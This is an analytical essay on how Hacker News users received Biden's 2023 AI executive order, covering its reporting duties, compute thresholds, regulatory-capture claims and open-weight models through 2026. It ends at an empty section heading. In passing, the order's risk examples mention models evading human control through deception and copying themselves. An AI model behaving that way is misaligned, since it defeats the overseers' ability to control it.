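# How Hacker News Received Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI

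## The order and the Hacker News threads

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies, and it needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute to bind anyone else. Biden assigned agencies tasks ranging from visas for AI researchers to screening synthetic DNA orders. He also directed the Department of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their work to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

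Programmers and company founders began arguing about the order on Hacker News the day Biden signed it. Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and trains startups, runs the site. HackerNoon's *Silicon Valley Must Not Turn Away from Politics* describes it as one of the most popular sites in the world among developers and entrepreneurs, who had reason to read a federal order on AI as a rule about their own work.

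### How a discussion forms on Hacker News

Users submit links, vote for the ones they like and comment on them. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission, and comments in a thread are ranked the same way. Users need 501 points of "karma", roughly the upvotes on their posts minus the downvotes, to downvote a comment and 30 to flag one, according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News*. Established users therefore have more say than newcomers over which comments fall in the ranking.

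One participant in a later discussion of the order complained that early comments set the tone before a post reaches the front page, and that the top-voted ones often come from people who have read only the title. Other users cannot easily object, because the Hacker News guidelines forbid remarks on whether someone has read the article. This is one person's impression, but it is especially relevant to 30 October, when the text of the order was not yet available to early commenters.

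A long argument can also lower a story's rank. The FAQ lists software that demotes "overheated discussions", and *How ranking works* (2013), an analysis of the site's code and behaviour, estimates how that software worked ten years before the order. Once a story had at least 40 comments, and more comments than upvotes, the software multiplied its score by a power of the ratio of votes to comments. The published code squared the ratio, but the analyst suspected that the live site cubed it. A story with 100 votes and 200 comments would keep a quarter of its score under the square, or an eighth under the cube. The site may have changed the rule by 2023, but if it had not, a thread about the order with several hundred comments needed at least as many upvotes to avoid the penalty.

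Politics is a contentious subject on Hacker News. After the 2016 US election, the head of its community, Daniel Gackle, asked users to flag all political stories for a week, according to Quartz's *Silicon Valley's premier news source is halting all political debate*. The standing rule is milder: users may discuss policy but should not use the site for "political or ideological battle". When a user complained of downvotes in the main thread about Biden's order, a reply quoted the guidelines and added that people there probably did want to discuss AI regulation, so long as they were careful "to mute the political sides of the debate". That advice favours arguments about technology, markets and law over arguments about Biden. Some partisan comments remain, including "Dictatorship in another form".

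### What the order required of developers

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), set out the reporting duties. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models, the order's name for large general models that could be dangerous if misused. These companies had to report their current and planned training work, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they kept the weights secure. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws or harmful behaviour in an AI system, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

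The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to individuals and organisations of any kind, while the model reports applied only to companies. Under Section 4.2(c), Commerce would propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train large models.

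Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model, and a model has to meet every part of the definition. Its developer must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and be usable in a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

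- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The last part of the definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can measure how well a model performs before it exists. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, however, section 4.2(b) used a simpler test, applying the reporting duties to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, 10^26 operations in most cases.

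Section 4.2 required companies to submit reports but not to seek approval. A company did not have to get a licence, pass a government test, or hold a model back while officials read its results. The section also did not tie the reports to a model's release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, a company had to send only the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to send.

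Section 4.6 dealt separately with models whose weights anyone can download. In it, Biden acknowledged that publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also substantial security risks, for instance because users can remove the safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society and to send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. Under section 4.4, the Secretary of Homeland Security was similarly to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone build weapons. The order itself did not limit the publication of models, but readers who feared future limits could find support in the text.

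### From fact sheet to full text

Few of these details were public when the argument began, because for most of the working day the public had only a White House fact sheet summarising the order. In a story that Fortune posted at 6:11 a.m. Eastern time, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden would sign the order that day. The morning newsletter from Axios (2023) summarised its contents from the fact sheet. Andrews's *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI* and The CyberWire's *The US Executive Order on artificial intelligence is out* both confirm that the fact sheet came out before the text. The signing ceremony began at 2:45 p.m., according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023). Financial-policy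 analysts at FedFin wrote that the detailed order came out in the late afternoon, after selected versions had circulated privately for days.

That summary, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), differs from the order on the points that mattered most to developers. It applies the reporting duty to "any foundation model that poses a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health, with no number or definition. It says NIST will set "rigorous standards" for red-team testing "to ensure safety before public release", whereas section 4.1 of the order has NIST write guidelines to help developers run such tests. Its paragraph on reporting ends by saying that the measures will make AI systems safe "before companies make them public", which is easy to read as a condition of release. It does not mention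 models with downloadable weights.

A senior official told Axios that the duty would apply only to future models above a certain level of computing power and would not remove any existing AI tool from the market. The fact sheet did not mention either point.

Many comments in the main Hacker News thread make sense only against this background. At least three quoted the same "serious risk" sentence from the fact sheet, and one asked what legal test could decide which models it covered. Another commenter asked what the White House meant by sharing test results: "Do we need approval or just acknowledgement?" The answer is in the order but not in the fact sheet, and someone else supposed that the government could declare any AI a serious risk and keep it from the public. Two commenters noted that the order's text had not been published yet. One of them admitted that they therefore had no idea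 what "safety tests" meant, but still argued that the government could not lawfully use such tests to block a release.

Without the order's definitions, people borrowed others. One commenter linked to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document, and quoted its definition of an "automated system". Someone objected that the definition would cover a program that emails subscribers. The objection was fair, but the reporting duty did not depend on the Blueprint.

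Other comments must have been posted in the late afternoon or later, because they quote the order itself. One quotes its general definition of artificial intelligence from section 3(b), then gives a few lines of Python that choose at random between pizza and ice cream for dinner, under the line "Oops, I made a regulated artificial intelligence!" The section 3(b) definition is very broad, as the joke suggests, but the reporting duty rests on the much narrower definition in section 3(k). Another commenter quotes the computing threshold and tries to work out how long a single chip would take to reach it.

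Having the text did not clear up every misunderstanding, even among professionals. Platformer's reporter attended the signing and knew the threshold, yet *Biden seeks to rein in AI* told readers that companies above it must test their models and share the results before release. That is closer to the fact sheet than to section 4.2. The blogger Zvi took more care in *On the Executive Order*, deliberately reading the fact sheet first and then revising the commentary against the full text. On Hacker News, comments from the morning stay up unrevised beside comments from people who had read the order, and later visitors cannot always tell them apart.

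### The two threads and their limits

The main thread is item 38067314, which had 334 comments according to a comment linking to it from a later thread. That later thread, item 38103638, is smaller and dates from the days that followed. By then some participants knew the order well. When one worried that more and more models would fall under the reporting duty as chips got faster, another quoted section 4.2(b) to show that the threshold was explicitly temporary. But someone else in the thread was still asking where to find the details.

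It is unclear which page the later thread was discussing, but the most likely subject is the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST for evaluating advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *At the Direction of President Biden*, a press release that WKGC (2023) reprinted on 1 November. Participants in the thread joked about names for a new agency, and when one of them saw no sign yet of rules that would protect established companies, another replied that "an agency needs to exist before it can be captured". In the release, Commerce promised standards and testing environments, and a commenter who had feared over-regulation wrote that "standards and testing environments don't sound so bad". This match is not conclusive, because section 4.1 of the order also has NIST working on guidelines and testing environments. The uncertainty matters little, since the institute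 was to support the duties that the order gave to Commerce, and most of the thread is about regulating AI in general or about the order itself.

Both threads survive in archived copies that keep the wording of the comments but omit user names, votes, posting times and reply structure. The copies show which arguments people made, but not how many readers agreed or whether one user wrote several of the comments on the same side. Some remarks are unclear without the comments they replied to. One says "Government cannot regulate it", and nothing in the copy shows what "it" was. Without posting times, the only way to date a comment is by what its writer evidently had or had not read.

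Three disputes recur in the remaining comments. Many commenters thought the order would protect large AI companies from smaller rivals and from freely downloadable models. Some borrowed the words of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, who had accused OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that week of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Others argued over whether the amount of computation used to train a model was a sensible measure of its danger. The third dispute was over whether the president had the power to impose any of the order's requirements on private companies, and whether a court would uphold them.

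## Whether the order favoured large companies over open-weight models

Critics in both threads feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up benefiting the companies they were meant to restrain. They expected startups and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, to lose out.

### The critics' argument

One commenter in the main thread argued that the fixed cost of testing would favour established companies. If the government made every AI company run a testing programme that needed a team of 20, an established company could easily hire them. A startup might not have 20 employees in total, and it would need the same team however little it sold. Fewer startups would enter the market, so established companies would face less competition, whether or not anyone in government intended this. The commenter accepted that AI carried "genuine risks" but thought that someone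 abroad would exploit them anyway, so "pulling the ladder up" could be a major mistake. Another commenter wrote a mock advertisement for auditors who, for a reasonable fee, would help companies satisfy "lengthy and ambiguous best practice checklists".

Open-weight developers have the additional problem that they cannot supervise a model after publishing it. The day after the signing, the researchers Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that no developer could satisfy a duty to prevent certain uses of a model once its weights were public. Serious legal liability for misuse would therefore amount to a ban on releasing weights.

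One commenter pasted Yann LeCun's post on regulatory capture. LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Meta, complained of "massive corporate lobbying" and warned that if regulation ended open-source AI, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". He was an interested party too, since Meta published the weights of its Llama models and competed with the companies he accused.

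The other researcher was Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who had told an interviewer that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open source. He was attacking proposals to license AI, a narrower target than the thread suggested, and Biden's order contained no licensing scheme. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" and favoured "thoughtful regulation".

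Ng later called President Trump's executive order on AI a "reasonable compromise" in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and it lets companies volunteer to give the government early access to new models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). It also rules out mandatory licensing, as National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

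The most specific prediction in the main thread concerned Llama 3, which Meta had not yet released. A commenter asked whether Meta would be "forbidden from releasing the model" if it failed the government's safety test, and predicted that only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon would be able to release foundation models. The next comment in the archived copy reads "Yes". Others doubted that a ban could work. One wrote that Meta could release the model privately, knowing that it would probably turn up on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

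Some critics thought the order would also fail abroad. One predicted that no other country would comply and that foreign governments would see the rules as a chance for their own companies to catch up. Another expected AI companies to move their research out of the United States, as some developers of encryption software had done in the 1990s.

### The replies

Some participants thought the government was asking for very little. "They're not suggesting the banning of anything", one wrote, only that developers make their models safe and show how they did it. The order required only reports, which is even less than this commenter described.

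Another reply accepted that newcomers were at a disadvantage but denied that regulation was the cause. The commenter said that Anthropic, the most recent company to become a leading developer, had hired a critical mass of former OpenAI employees and raised $700 million within a year, and that no "scrappy genius in college" was going to build a leading model with or without the order. If each member of the 20-person testing team cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $10 million, or less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic had raised. That supports the reply, but the same sum could ruin a small group that adapts existing models, so it matters a great deal whether such groups had to test and report at all.

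One commenter worried that approval requirements would kill startups. Another replied that the fear was premature because there were "no real incumbents" yet, since only hardware companies were making real money from AI and nobody knew what commercial AI would look like. This is a weak defence of the order, because an early rule can affect which companies become incumbents.

A longer reply argued that software companies almost never seek regulation because they can move staff and money quickly between opportunities, so they gain little from protecting a single market. The commenter thought the companies and Biden had made a political bargain "long on symbolism and short on real impact", in which he wanted the industry on his side and it wanted to protect its reputation. That may be true of software in general, but the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly asking governments to act.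 In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

In the later thread, a commenter argued that an agency must exist before anyone can capture it, and joked that there had not been time for "a single revolving-door hire". This defends the order but also implies that capture could come later. It does not address the critics' main charge, that companies had influenced the rules before any agency began to apply them.

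One commenter argued that if AI really could wipe out humanity, governments should control it as they control weapons-grade plutonium, and the effect on small companies would hardly matter. The commenter did not believe in the extinction risk and urged other sceptics to dispute it directly. This is a good point, because harm to competition counts heavily only if the danger is modest or the rule does little to reduce it. But Biden's order rested on other dangers, including weapons and cyberattacks, and people can take those seriously while still asking how much a rule burdens small developers.

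### Whether companies lobbied for the order

Commenters often merged the claim that AI companies lobbied for the order with the claim that its terms would help them. Either could be true without the other, because a company can misjudge a rule it asks for, and a rule that no company wanted can still keep competitors out. Establishing the lobbying claim would require knowing what the companies asked officials for and which requests reached the text. The claim about the terms depends on what compliance cost and who had to pay.

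Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, also merged the two claims. In *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), he called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture". He wrote that incumbents had shaped it through lobbyists and White House contacts, but cited no meeting or document. He said he had "no idea" where the computing threshold came from, and offered "a good guess" that people testifying before Congress had proposed it to disadvantage their rivals. Near the end he made a weaker claim, that the order was at least "enormously beneficial to incumbents".

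In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published in the week of the order, the analyst Ben Thompson counted the signatories of the May statement on extinction by employer. There were 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, 81 from Google and seven from Microsoft. Two junior employees had signed from Meta, and nobody from Apple or Amazon. Thompson concluded that the early winners in AI were the most eager to alarm Washington, though he called this reading "ultra-cynical".

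His explanation fits almost any result. By his account, OpenAI's employees signed because their company was ahead, while Google's signed because their company was slow to release products and would benefit from general caution. The count is also what one would expect if the people closest to the most powerful systems were sincerely the most worried. SiliconANGLE reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, made a related objection to Ng that week, saying he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Signing a one-sentence statement in May was also different from lobbying for the reporting duties that Biden ordered in October.

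Better evidence appeared later in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). In it, Republican Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that staff of RAND, a research organisation, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which contained the reporting duties. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and a RAND researcher, Tasha McCauley, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

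Cruz's letter is partisan, and it goes too far in calling Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND, the charitable arm of these companies. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz did have a financial interest, as a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in the month of the order. Matheny divided the money among projects such as a technology policy training programme and a centre for research on China, as listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

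The Washington Examiner also traced links between Open Philanthropy and Ben Buchanan, a technology adviser to Biden. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. So people with ties to AI companies probably helped write section 4, but none of this shows that a company asked for it.

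### Whether the terms helped large companies

Sinofsky illustrated the harm by imagining a rule from the early days of databases that let only IBM build large ones. Everyone else had to stay under a size limit or accept rules too expensive for a small company, and IBM had a head start because it helped write the rules. The comparison fails because Biden's order gave no company such an exemption. OpenAI and Google had to report if they trained a model above the threshold, while a startup that trained a smaller one did not.

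Thompson was more plainly mistaken when he wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits if they were "registered and approved". Such a rule would favour firms with large legal departments, but the order had no approval step. Sinofsky also counted 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI, and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. Most of those officials sat on a White House council that coordinated the agencies' work, and companies had to send their reports to the Department of Commerce.

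In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani wrote that they thought the order was, on balance, good news for openness. They sorted proposed AI policies into six groups by how each might affect openness, and found provisions from five of them in the order. The order left out the sixth group, licensing and liability, which they considered hostile to open models. They wrote that the reporting duty was not "a deal breaker", because every open model to date was well below the reporting threshold. People who adapted a published model would not have to register the result. They also welcomed instructions to promote competition in AI and a pilot programme to give academic researchers more computing resources.

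They worried that registration might lead to licensing, and that some developers might keep their models just below the threshold if reporting proved burdensome. They also criticised the lack of any requirement to disclose training data or how people used a model.

Reporting could take little effort at first. A reader commenting on *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a compilation by Zvi, suggested that Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, could comply by telling the government that it had run no tests. That was a fair reading of the testing provision until NIST issued its guidance, but a company covered by the order would still have had to file the other reports.

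More than 1,800 people, including LeCun, Ng and Narayanan, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published the same week. They warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power and hurt competition, but they did not mention Biden's order. Narayanan evidently saw no conflict between defending open models and welcoming most of the order.

The reporting duty in the signed order fell mainly on the companies that critics expected it to protect. The critics' stronger argument was about possible later rules, since the order also directed the Commerce Department to recommend a policy on open weights.

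### Llama 3 and the government's report on open weights

Meta did not need government approval to release the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, or to publish the weights of the family's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, that July. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) announced the July release.

Both were also too small to trigger a report. The standard estimate of training computation, used for example in *UberWeb* (2026), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), an engineering paper that used one of the models. For the largest model this gives:

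6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 × 10^23 operations, according to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), or less than a hundredth of the threshold. The prediction about Llama 3 was therefore wrong. But because Llama 3 fell below the threshold, it doesn't show how much the reporting duty would have burdened an open-weight developer above it. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it, which left little time to find out.

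A week after Llama 3.1 came out, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on open weights, for which it had received 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, or accepting and promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in the future.

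NTIA accepted much of what the critics believed about competition. It wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers", and that restrictions would place substantial burdens on open-weight developers and should require significant evidence of risk. It also agreed that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The French company Mistral AI had published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, much as the commenter had imagined Meta's model reaching the Pirate Bay. But NTIA left open the possibility of restricting future models, including by requiring a licence before release. The fear of later limits was reasonable, although the first official recommendation was against imposing them.

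### Open-weight models in late 2026

NTIA advised the government to track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, because restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay on a common index of test scores. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind in November 2026 and still led the open-weight models on 3 December.

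Open models are also close behind on other measures. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models on 1 September are closed and the next four are open, and open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. The large companies have kept their lead, but open-weight models have not disappeared, as some commenters feared they would.

American open-weight models have fallen further behind. The best of them in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure, more than twice the delay of Llama 3.1. Mozilla found that Chinese developers built seven of the eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. This looks like what the commenter predicted when he or she said other countries would catch up while American companies obeyed the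 rules. But the order is unlikely to be the cause, because it did not restrict the release of weights and had been out of force for almost two years when Ergo appeared. Other governments also acted in 2023. Narayanan and colleagues noted that the G7 countries issued a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI on the same day as Biden's order.

By 2026, the argument in Washington was about where open models came from. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the Trump administration reportedly revived a plan to ban Chinese models on cybersecurity grounds. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce, and that critics expected it to stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

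## Whether the computing threshold made sense

The argument over startups and open-weight models depended partly on how many developers would cross the reporting threshold. Some commenters tried to calculate this, while others thought that counting operations was the wrong way to find dangerous models.

### The interim numbers

Section 4.2(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second when training AI.

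All three were placeholders. Commerce was to replace them, and regularly update the replacements, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

### How long it would take to reach them

One commenter in the main thread thought the requirement was "not that high" and calculated how soon a single Nvidia H100, then a leading chip for training AI, would produce a regulated model:

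10^23 operations ÷ 3,958 trillion per second ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 292 days

The division is correct, but 10^23 is the threshold for biological models. The threshold for a chatbot is 10^26, which the same chip would take about 800 years to reach.

Real training is slower still. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that Nvidia's figure of 3,958 trillion assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. Training generally cannot use it, which halves the rate. Even a well-run training job then achieves only about 40 per cent of the remaining speed. On these assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $69 million, or $104 million after adding 50 per cent for bugs and failed runs.

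| Operations | One H100 at the commenter's rate | One H100 at Clark's rate | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 292 days | about 4 years | $69,000 |
| 10^26 | about 800 years | about 4,000 years | $69 million |

The commenter's mistake does draw attention to how low the biological threshold was. Many small companies could afford $69,000, while Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run. It is less clear whether a small biology company would have had to report. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* notes that section 4.2(b) applies the thresholds to "any model", but the required disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters. The paper supposes that any model above a threshold would be a dual-use foundation model. That is doubtful in biology, because a developer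 can reach 10^23 operations with a much smaller model by training it on more data.

The same commenter asked whether training an image-recognition network "on an endless loop" would eventually trigger the duty. Reaching the threshold on one chip would take thousands of years, and the duty would apply only if the network were also a dual-use foundation model.

A cluster at the reporting limit could cross the general threshold much sooner:

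10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 per second = 1 million seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 40 per cent efficiency, a cluster at the order's threshold would need about 29 days to train the smallest reportable model. Morrison Foerster estimated that such a cluster would hold around 50,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. At the commenter's 8-bit rate, about 25,000 would be enough. Biden's order did not specify which format to use.

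No model on the market in October 2023 is likely to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold by Morrison Foerster's calculation. In the later thread, a commenter wrote that something like GPT-4 "probably falls under reporting guidelines". The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. That estimate is rough, based on the hardware and the length of the training run, but the true figure would have to be almost five times higher for the commenter to be right. Morrison Foerster also cited an account in Time from a person at the White House briefing, who said an official had told them the threshold was meant to exclude current models but cover the next generation.

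### Dinner choices and search engines

The commenter who posted the joke program that picks pizza or ice cream for dinner worried instead that Biden had defined AI so broadly that ordinary software would come under federal control. Another commenter asked whether a script that called FFmpeg, a video-conversion tool, and added some random numbers would count as AI.

Biden took the definition of AI in section 3(b) from an existing federal statute. The definition's first sentence covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by humans, which includes a program that recommends dinner. The second sentence is harder to satisfy because it describes systems that perceive their environment, build models from those perceptions by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. A program that picks at random from a list of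 two does hardly any of this.

In any case, the program had no parameters and involved no training, so the reporting duty could not apply to it. The broad definition mattered mainly for the work Biden assigned to agencies. Under section 4.3, for example, they had to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, adapt safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and then take steps to make appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory. A power company could reasonably have asked which of its programs any such future rules would cover.

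One commenter complained that search engines had all far exceeded the computing threshold by "indexing and collating" and could answer questions about building weapons, yet nobody had restricted them. The first point misreads the rule, which counted only the operations used to train a model, not those used to index web pages. A search company with a large enough AI cluster would still have had to report the cluster.

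The commenter's second point, that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine already finds, is better. California's legislature accepted this two years later in SB 53, a law on advanced AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes from "catastrophic risk" the risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

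### Whether a fixed number would catch more developers each year

The commenter who mentioned GPT-4 also wrote that graphics chips had become a thousand times more powerful in ten years, and asked what would happen in the next two or five. If that growth continued and the hourly price of a chip stayed the same, Clark's $69 million training run would cost about $69,000 after a decade. An unchanged threshold would then cover small companies as well as the largest ones.

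Over shorter periods, higher spending increases training computation more than better chips do. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of larger budgets. Companies were therefore crossing the threshold mainly because they were spending more, which is roughly what a rule aimed at the biggest projects should detect.

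As far as outsiders can tell, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to cross the 10^26 threshold, in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, depending on investment and on how many companies kept up with the leaders. Epoch AI concluded that a fixed threshold could become difficult to operate within a few years.

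But more models do not necessarily mean more developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies and universities released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a small number of organisations increasingly dominated the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's central projection, which assumed that the number of notable models would keep growing by 18 per cent a year, may therefore be too high. The report also found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold the parameter counts and dataset sizes that outsiders need to estimate training computation. Without those numbers, only a reporting duty can produce a reliable count. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

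The threshold for computing clusters became outdated faster. By then the largest known AI data centre had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 14 times Morrison Foerster's estimate for a reportable cluster. The record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Commerce had the power to update the numbers but made little use of it. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal kept the thresholds in Biden's order of 10^26 operations for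 models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce said it expected to revise the conditions as technology advanced. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Trump revoked the order two months later.

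Some people thought the threshold was too high from the start. On another forum, a commenter worried about human extinction argued that reporting a training run burdens a company very little and is very useful to officials, which would mean Commerce should have lowered the threshold. This argument is reasonable if companies only have to report, but much weaker if reporting is a first step towards licences.

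### Whether computation measures danger

Some dangers people raised in the main thread had little to do with large models. One commenter linked to an interview about drug-discovery software that had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Another replied that conventional algorithms from the 1990s could have done the same with the same data, and that a potentially lethal molecule is a long way from a usable weapon. Someone else pointed out that a person could build a missile guidance system from smartphone parts. A general threshold of 10^26 would miss all of these. The lower threshold for biological models shows that Biden's officials saw part of the problem, but it would not cover software trained mainly on chemical data.

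For general-purpose models, computation is a better guide. Epoch AI hid the known amount of computation used to train each language model and estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is close enough to separate GPT-3 from a model near the threshold, but not to rank two models just above and just below it. Epoch AI also had to leave out models that used computation less efficiently than the Llama 3 family, because developers get better results from the same computation every year.

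Grok 4 is a good example of the limits. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that its initial training used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that its developer, xAI, lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI, defended computing thresholds in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, while accepting most of these limits. They compared a threshold to a speed limit, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. They thought computation was harder to disguise than most alternatives and easier to measure than danger itself. Developers can also usually tell in advance whether they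 are near the threshold.

Weil and colleagues expected any fixed number to become obsolete. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or let a model do more computation while answering a question. Either method can produce strong results from a model below the threshold. An old threshold can also cover models that turn out to be harmless. Weil and colleagues recommended using computation as a first filter and then testing what the models can do. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on a test of capabilities instead of a number.

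The 10^26 figure was a crude measure of danger, but it only decided who had to report, and it seems right to judge it on that basis. Wrongly including a harmless model would have meant some paperwork for a large company. Missing a dangerous one was the more serious error, and the threshold gave no protection against small specialised systems or against people who removed the safeguards from a published model.

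### Regulating applications instead of research

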